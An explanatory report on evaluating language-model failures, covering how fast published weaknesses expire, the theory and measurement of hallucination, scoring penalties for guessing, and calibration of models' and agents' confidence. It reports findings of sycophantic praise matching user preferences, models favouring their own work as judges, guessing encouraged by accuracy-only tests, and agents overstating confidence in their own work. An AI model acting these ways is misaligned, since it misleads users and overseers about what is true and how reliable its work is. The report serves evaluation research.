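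Twenty people judged 20 questions, learned the descriptions, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). The average gain was 20 percentage points for those without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 for the rest. Everyone learned the descriptions and saw the same questions twice, so seeing the questions again may account for some of the gain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after online workers in a pilot had given nonsensical explanations and misread instructions.

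The lesson made people better at anticipating the model's failures in some subjects and worse in others. Their accuracy rose from 13 to 87 percent for questions on global facts and from 60 to 92 percent for elementary mathematics, but it fell from 64 to 12 percent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had apparently applied descriptions to questions they didn't clearly fit. A condition as exact as the leap-year one would largely prevent this mistake.

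### How long a description stays true

A user who has learned a model's weaknesses may find that the next model no longer has them. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured how strong the effect was in each model, fitted a trend over time, and compared the trend's level in September 2026 with the level in the original paper. They called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained.

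By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44 percent) had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. The expired ones were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, doing arithmetic badly in other number bases, or overlooking facts in the middle of a long document. Findings about preferences and judgment lasted better. The three that had grown stronger were that models favour their own work when acting as judges, give praise that follows the user's own preference, and are poor at generating random numbers.

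*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian press report on the study by Губайловский, gives the average lifetime of a finding as about 16 months after publication. Lifetimes ranged from about six weeks, for a habit of reasoning at length about simple sums, to more than three years, for a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient". The average excludes the 28 findings that haven't expired. About 60 percent of the effects were still visible in new models two years after publication, so a typical finding lasts considerably longer than 16 months.

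Widely cited weaknesses may also disappear faster than obscure ones, because developers know about them and have good reason to fix them. A famous test question may end up in the training text along with its answer. Queen and Zou judge a finding by the trend across all the models, so a failure they count as expired can remain common in a particular model, and a company that still runs a small model from 2024 can't ignore the older warnings.

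Invented citations show that the rate of a failure can change much more than its form. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented any, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that the rate for the leading models is now at or close to zero. Yet fake cases still reached a US court in 2026, since people use many models in many ways, and hallucinations about specialised subjects had only weakened in Queen and Zou's tests. Readers can still catch an invented source by looking it up. The old description of the failure therefore remains useful, although the old rate would badly mislead someone using a current model.

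Some effects reverse direction between older and newer models. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran identical tests on models from four years of releases. Adding "right?" to the end of a statement changed how often models endorsed it by up to 32 percentage points. Older models became more likely to agree, but newer ones became less likely. Someone who had learned from older models to discount a chatbot's agreement after such a question would be correcting in the wrong direction with newer ones.

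Research papers often describe models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examines 1,845 publications that compare language models and finds that the median model was 15.6 months old when the comparison appeared online. In 2026, about 69 percent of the comparisons involved models at least a year old. A failure reported in a new paper may come from a model that is several releases out of date.

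Within a single release, a description can be much more stable. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, chosen because it got them right only sometimes, so that small changes would show. Accuracy was 58.4 percent in the first ten days, 59.2 in the next ten and 57.1 in the last ten, differences small enough to be chance. A change of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

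A model's behaviour can change even if its name doesn't. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model, tested again a year later under exactly the same name, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. When providers replaced a model, its successor had the same bias, but in a different size and form. A general warning that these models treat founders unequally therefore stayed true for longer than any precise account of who lost out and by how much. The providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, so an evaluator may get very little warning that her description is no longer true.

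## Hallucination as one failure mode or several

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model produces. A chatbot hallucinates when it gives a stranger's birthday as 7 March, cites a court case that doesn't exist, or gets a figure wrong while summarising a contract. Evaluators often count all of these in one hallucination rate, even though they may be different failure modes.

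### Contradicting a source and stating false facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten runs it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt and has only one. They also asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

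A statement can be wrong in one of these senses and right in the other. Suppose a user pastes in an old annual report that lists a company's staff as 200, and the chatbot's summary gives 250. If the company has since grown to 250, the summary is true but contradicts its source. A summary that gave 200 would match the source but be out of date. The user can find the mismatch by checking the report, but she needs another source for the current number.

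"Hallucination" alone doesn't meet the working definition of a failure mode. It describes an output but not the conditions under which such outputs occur, so an evaluator can't use it to identify risky questions in advance. The description is also broad enough to include isolated mistakes, such as the chatbot's conversion of 40 miles into 46.4 kilometres, which was false and plausible. A theory of why models hallucinate could supply the missing conditions.

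### Why predicting text leads to false statements

The best-developed theory comes from Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of it, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The theory begins with pretraining, the first stage of training. False statements in the training text can cause hallucinations, so the researchers exclude that cause by assuming that every statement in the text is true. They then prove that a model that imitates this text well will still produce some kinds of falsehood.

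The proof compares writing with judging. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. The judging task mixes equal numbers of valid texts, drawn from the training distribution, and wrong texts, drawn at random from E. Any language model can do this task if someone sets a cutoff: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If j is the share of texts that the model misjudges in this way, the probability that it writes something wrong is at least

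2j − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge a text. The first is to put a wrong text above the cutoff. Each wrong text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model writes each one above the cutoff with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice that share. The second is to put a valid text below the cutoff. Suppose such texts make up 10 percent of the training distribution, and therefore 5 percent of the judging task. If δ is zero, the model must also place 10 percent of its own output below the cutoff. Valid texts there get very little of that probability, at most |V|/|E| in total, so nearly all of the 10 percent goes to wrong texts.

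For example, suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person it has never read about, and it gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date, including the right one, has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the model gets half of the judging task wrong. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

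A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text consists of birthdays, such a model matches it as badly as possible, so its δ is 1 and the minimum error rate falls to zero. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution because, whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would make the model better at predicting the training text.

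### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell from millions of examples, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so it can't work out one person's from anyone else's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthday facts.

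The share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much the model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model doesn't necessarily get the facts it saw once wrong. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. In the same way, a training text that mentions many people only once implies that there are many others it doesn't mention.

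The exact bound is weaker than the slogan. If s is the share of training examples that are the only one about their fact, N the number of examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99 percent the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with s at 20 percent and δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is only 7.7 percent with a million examples and 18 percent with 100 million. With 10,000, it is negative and therefore useless. For large N, the bound is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method whose error rate is hardly higher than s.

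The theory lets an evaluator state beforehand the conditions under which errors should be common. For example, it predicts that a model will often be wrong about the birthdays of people whom its training text rarely mentions, and that the wrong answers will share a form, a specific but incorrect date. Developers rarely publish their training text, but an evaluator can roughly estimate how often it mentions a person from something like the number of visits to that person's Wikipedia page.

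Invented references don't fit this explanation. Publications tend to appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in the reference lists of other papers, so few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can also be unable to represent a distinction it needs. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so the probabilities it gives "her mind" and "his mind" don't change between the two sentences, and it will be wrong at least half the time.

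The miscounted Ds have a similar cause. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out the word and counts correctly. The two errors need different remedies, because spelling out a stranger's name would not reveal her birthday.

### How test scores reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train their models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. In November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none answered "I don't know". Guessing would have been the right strategy on most tests, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, but a guess might earn a point.

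Nine of the ten influential tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, marks answers from 1 to 10, with a suggested score of 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and declined the other 63.2 percent. O4-mini scored higher on accuracy alone, though it was wrong nearly four times as often. When both models were told that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

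A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, an evaluator sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

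L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer must be 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent, and 9 points for 90 percent. With a penalty of 3 points, a model that is 60 percent sure should decline, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points. A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. Without a penalty, guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still scores better on average than declining. In the comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a penalty of about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

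Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluators should state the penalty in each question, which they call an "open rubric", and do so in the mainstream tests developers already compete on. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model can adjust to a stated penalty, but no model can suit every situation if the penalty is hidden.

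A February 2026 test on SimpleQA applied a simple remedy for hallucination to four large models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring the remedy looked harmful because it lowered all four models' accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's, for example, fell from 71 to 61 percent. When the models were told they would lose 1 point for each wrong answer, the remedy raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 0.46 to 0.55. The remedy also raised every model's score when the 1-point penalty was hidden, so the penalty mattered more to this result than telling the models about it. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points and no remedy, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

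### Objections to the theory

The theorem limits models that imitate their training text faithfully, and a developer can avoid this limit by accepting more refusals. It is easily mistaken for a proof that hallucination is inevitable, as many people have argued. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the 2025 paper, replies that models can abstain when they are uncertain. The paper gives the extreme example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and declines everything else. This program never hallucinates, but few people would want it as a chatbot.

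Another objection is that a model with web access can look up the birthday. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but reply that some questions have no findable answer and that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. Search also doesn't help a model count letters.

The argument about incentives has less evidence behind it than the theorem. Guessing is provably the best strategy for getting a high accuracy score, and developers plausibly choose training methods by such scores. But the SimpleQA experiment only compared finished models with and without a remedy. It did not test whether a model trained with penalties for wrong answers hallucinates less than one trained under ordinary scoring. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers, so a model could learn to guess less when penalties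 are stated and still guess in ordinary conversation.

If the argument is right, it is the best reason to treat hallucination as one failure mode, because a habit of guessing when unsure would explain both the invented birthday and the invented court case. That habit would not explain errors a model makes with high confidence.

### Errors that depend on the prompt

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) distinguished errors that appear only under some versions of a prompt from errors that persist across them. They gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions from eight tests and varied each prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. One medical question was about treating a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. The base version of Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The version trained to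 follow instructions chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, every time.

Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy on Med-HALT, the medical test this question comes from, stayed close to 35 percent whatever the prompt. Yet its answer changed at least once on 60.5 percent of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was about equally accurate, but its answers changed on only 31 percent. The researchers call this share "ambiguity". Trying more versions of the prompt can raise it but never lower it, so the numbers are comparable only between models that received the same versions.

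To sort individual questions, they calculated how likely two randomly chosen versions of the prompt were to get the same answer, and used 80 percent as the cutoff. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, most errors stayed the same across prompts. On Med-HALT, a much larger share changed, as if the models were guessing. Accuracy on the two tests was often similar, so this difference did not show up in the accuracy scores.

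Ganesh and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that common hallucination detectors detect consistency and not correctness. They tried four detectors on three tests. Average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but they also differed significantly between right and wrong answers in six. Four of the other six combinations involved TruthfulQA, where the errors are mostly consistent.

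Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made more of their answers consistently right. It also turned many consistent errors into inconsistent ones, because a slightly different wording of the question could retrieve a different passage. A developer who adds retrieval may therefore need a different way to catch the remaining errors.

### Errors despite knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that it has just answered correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations by whether the model has the right information and how certain it is of its wrong answer. They asked three small open models each trivia question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were right. Fewer than 6 percent of the questions fell in between.

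When the known questions were asked again with different instructions, the models got between 4 and 14 percent of them wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the instructions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The instructions may not be the only reason for the errors, because the first round of prompts included three worked examples and the later ones only one.

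Simhi and colleagues used steering to test whether the two groups differed. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal calculations to push it toward true answers. It adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right information. It corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification, though steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected.

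Hallucinations are hardest to address when a model has learned the correct answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty. A model that lacks a fact can look it up, and one that is uncertain can decline to answer, but these errors trigger neither remedy. Simhi and colleagues found that methods that reduced hallucinations well on average did disproportionately badly on these cases.

### Which detector catches which error

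Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts hallucinations by which detector would catch them. A consistency check repeats the same question several times and flags answers that differ. A probability check flags answers the model gave a low probability. A third kind of detector, a judge, is another model that assesses whether the answer is true. Combining the results of the consistency and probability checks gives four types of hallucination, whose initials spell DECK. The last column is calculated from Chauhan's worked example, in which Llama-3-8B got 205 of 500 trivia questions wrong.

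| Type | Answers in repeated runs | Model's confidence | Escapes | Share of the 205 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Different | High | Probability check | 11% |
| Entrenched | Same | High | Consistency and probability checks | 17% |
| Confabulation | Different | Low | Neither check | 58% |
| Knotted | Same | Low | Consistency check | 14% |

In principle a judge can catch all four types, but it will miss an entrenched error if it learned the same misconception from similar training text. A developer who ran both checks on this model would catch 83 percent of the errors, but each check would also flag about a fifth of the right answers.

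The shares depend on Chauhan's cutoff between high and low, which he set separately for each model and test. The shares also differ between models. GPT-4o made fewer errors than Llama-3-8B on the same trivia test, but its errors were harder to detect. The best detector of each kind scored 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama and 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chauhan's other percentages need careful interpretation because they include correct answers. For questions about well-known people and things, 53 to 87 percent of answers fell into the entrenched group, which also includes correct answers that the model repeats confidently. For obscure subjects, confabulations were the largest group for all three models, at 38 to 50 percent of answers, which fits the theory about rarely mentioned facts.

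The detectors did worst on 500 questions that have no known answer. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 detectors scored below chance. Chauhan attributes this to confident fabrications that the models repeat, and reports that 72 percent of GPT-4o's answers were entrenched. But GPT-4o's consistency measure was zero on all 500 questions, and the cutoff classified them all as "consistent", so the 72 percent doesn't show that GPT-4o repeated its answers. The grading was also crude, because software looked for phrases such as "I don't know" and counted cautious answers worded differently as fabrications. The results do show that none of these detectors should be trusted with unanswerable questions.

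None of the four types meets the working definition of a failure mode, because a description such as "the same wrong answer with high confidence" doesn't specify which questions will produce the error. The types are useful when combined with a condition. "Popular misconceptions, repeated with confidence" and "dates for obscure people, different in every run" both specify the risky questions and the form of the error, and they require different checks. Hallucination is best treated as a family of failure modes like these, with some isolated mistakes mixed in. These failure modes also change at different speeds, as Queen and Zou's results for invented citations and specialised subjects show.

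### What a hallucination rate counts

A published hallucination rate can be the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, by the questions the model tried to answer, or by the questions it didn't get right. The last measures how often a model gives a false answer when it should have declined. The table shows all three rates, in percent, for the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues. The figures for the four larger models are calculated from rounded scores, so those in the last column may be off by a few points.

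| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | No answer | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 28 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 47 | 86 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 45 | 48 |
| o4-mini | 21 | 77 | 3 | 79 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 21 | 63 | 57 | 25 |

Of the four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate across all questions but the highest across the questions each model didn't get right. It answered the most questions correctly, but it almost always gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining. Claude Opus 4.5 answered far fewer correctly and declined about half of the rest. The rate for all questions is more useful for choosing a model to answer questions like those in SimpleQA, but the last column matters more if users often ask about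 things no model can know, such as the company's internal affairs.

These rates come from one test, SimpleQA, whose questions cover details such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. A chatbot that helps people write emails will therefore be wrong far less often. The rates also come from one period, and the developers of all these models have since released newer ones.

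Having Gemini 3 Pro answer twice cut its wrong answers from 28 to about 9 percent of all questions, and from 97 to about 23 percent of the questions it didn't get right. Most of the remaining wrong answers were ones the model had given both times, so asking a third time would probably not remove many of them.

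## Miscalibration as a failure visible only across many answers

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, a model that estimates its chances at 80 percent when they are really 60 percent will answer questions it should decline. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right.

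Suppose the chatbot that converted 40 miles into 46.4 kilometres had added that it was 90 percent sure. The conversion is wrong, but the 90 percent may still be sound, because a calibrated system gets about one in ten such answers wrong. An evaluator who collects 100 answers given with 90 percent confidence should expect about ten errors. If she finds 30, the confidence is too high, since a calibrated system would do that badly in fewer than one in ten million samples of this size. Yet she can't identify any one of the 30 as the miscalibrated answer. A single wrong answer can prove miscalibration only when the system claimed to be 100 percent sure.

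Miscalibration therefore can't be an isolated mistake. Detecting it also takes a different comparison from the leap-year error, which stood out because the chatbot did better on other questions. An overconfident model may well make fewer errors when it states 90 percent confidence than when it states 60 percent. Its error rate at 90 percent confidence is too high only compared with the 10 percent which that confidence implies.

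*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of confidence: the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly in another, and most users see only the text. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration score in any of the reports.

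### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent and 90 to 100 percent, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. If bin i contains nᵢ of the N answers, with accuracy aᵢ and average confidence cᵢ, then

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 with 60 percent confidence and gets 55 right. Then

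ECE = ½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125

so the model's confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 80 of the first hundred answers and 70 of the second had been right, the model would be 10 points overconfident in the first bin and 10 points underconfident in the second, for an ECE of 0.10. If all 200 answers were in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75 percent, and the ECE would be zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

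Narrow bins avoid this problem but contain fewer answers, so chance affects each bin's accuracy more. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy on 20 answers given with 80 percent confidence will differ from 80 percent by about 7 points on average. With 2,000 answers, the average difference is less than one point. These chance differences don't cancel out, because the formula ignores whether each gap is positive or negative. A small test therefore tends to make a well-calibrated model look worse than it is.

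Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. The chatbot in the leap-year example got 900 of 1,000 questions right. If it claimed 90 percent confidence every time, all its answers would fall in one bin and its ECE would be zero. But it got only 30 of the 60 leap-year questions right, so it was 40 points too confident on those. It got 92.6 percent of the other 940 right, so it was slightly underconfident on them. A system can therefore have a perfect calibration score and a serious failure mode, and an evaluator who suspects a failure on certain questions has to calculate the calibration error for those questions separately.

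### Calibration and discrimination

A chatbot that always reports 90 percent confidence also doesn't help users decide which answers to check. It would need discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This chatbot's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

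Another model might give 50 right answers with 99 percent confidence and 50 wrong ones with 95 percent. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration is terrible. With a separate bin for each level of confidence, its ECE is 0.48.

The Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both properties. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.09 while the second scores 0.45. But the second model's problem is much easier to fix. Anyone who knew about it could avoid every error by accepting only the answers given with 99 percent confidence, whereas no cutoff would separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because it ignores what the confidence figures mean. Their view holds for a user who sees a single answer,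 but less so for a company that can test a model first and choose a cutoff.

### How sure agents are of their own work

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which they change bookings and issue refunds for a simulated airline. They attempted each task five times.

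After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that its solution was correct. The agent could still see the whole conversation, and the prompt told it to consider whether it had run into errors or ambiguities, then reply with only a number from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this method because companies that use these models through the ordinary interfaces usually can't see token probabilities. They then calculated the ECE, AUROC and Brier score.

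Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. But on τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better.

Discrimination had not improved in the same way. On GAIA it had stagnated, and some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at recognising which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues report a general improvement on τ-bench, but it looks small in their curves, which show how accuracy changes when an agent's least confident results are left out. For most models, the curves look no different from leaving out results at random. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, each task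 is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy, so these results can't support fine comparisons between models.

The τ-bench set is small because 24 of the 50 original tasks had errors, such as wrong reference answers. These errors make agents look overconfident. If an agent is 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time, but one reference answer in ten is wrong, it will appear to be right only about 86 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, calibration improved more than almost every other metric.

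### Probabilities that contradict one another

Calibration shows up only across many answers, but a few answers to related questions can reveal that a model's probabilities are inconsistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Here X is an event, and the sum covers every possible state z of something the model has to infer. In one item, X is the closure of a textile plant. Three sources have reported on it, and one of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless. Given the sources' track records, the gazette has a 25.8 percent chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 11.4 percent if it is careful and 37.4 percent if it isn't, so the overall chance must be

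0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the closure with the probability its other answers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which give more weight to differences near 0 and 100 percent. If the direct answer were 35 percent and the other answers implied 30.7 percent, the gap would be about 0.2.

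A gap could arise because the model's answers change with the wording of the question. To check, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three gaps are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero and the problem is noise. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the model contradicts itself however the question is worded. An average over three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that:

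persistent gap² = average of (mean gap)² − noise²/3

The table shows the results for seven models. The last column gives the 95 percent interval for the persistent gap.

| Model | Average gap | Noise from wording | Persistent gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10–0.40 |
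| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00–0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10–0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00–0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15–0.48 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from wording, so averaging several answers should reduce GLM's gap but leave most of Gemini's. The intervals are wide because noise and persistent gaps were estimated from only 83 repeated cases.

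The persistent gaps mostly differed from item to item. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied and Gemini's tended to be lower, but these tendencies were small by comparison, so a developer can't correct either model by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Longer reasoning didn't help either. DeepSeek used about 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more consistent.

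A model can be coherent without being calibrated, as Potash points out. If it answered 50 percent to every question about the textile plant, its answers would be perfectly coherent but uninformative. A large gap is still a useful warning, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Depending on the model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. An evaluator can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer, but can't tell from it which of the model's answers to distrust.

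### Whether training on feedback damages calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that training on human feedback can leave a model worse calibrated than it was after pretraining. GPT-4 is now outdated, but newer research helps explain the result and shows where it holds.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibrated models. As in the theory of hallucination, correcting a consistent mismatch between confidence and accuracy would make a model better at predicting its training text, so pretraining tends to remove it. Rewarding answers that people or programs prefer has no such effect. To test this, the researchers drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the models that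 had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first.

The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This comparison separates the effect of feedback from that of other training, but it involves only one small model.

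*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after the whole second stage of training. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the researchers put the questions in the usual chat format. Because the comparison covers the whole stage, it doesn't show how much of the rise came from feedback. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. The 0.06 figure is based on token probabilities, and when the researchers asked for a percentage in words, even the pretrained models had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52.

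Many developers now train models by rewarding correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. When Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, its average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error counting only the overconfident bins, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If only right answers earn a reward, the best strategy is to give one right answer every time, so nothing in the training preserves the model's uncertainty.

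*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that ECE fell slightly after similar training of a smaller Qwen3 model. Accuracy rose, which narrowed its gap with confidence, but AUROC barely changed (from 0.806 to 0.809). Qwen3 models already receive this kind of training before release, so neither experiment shows its full effect.

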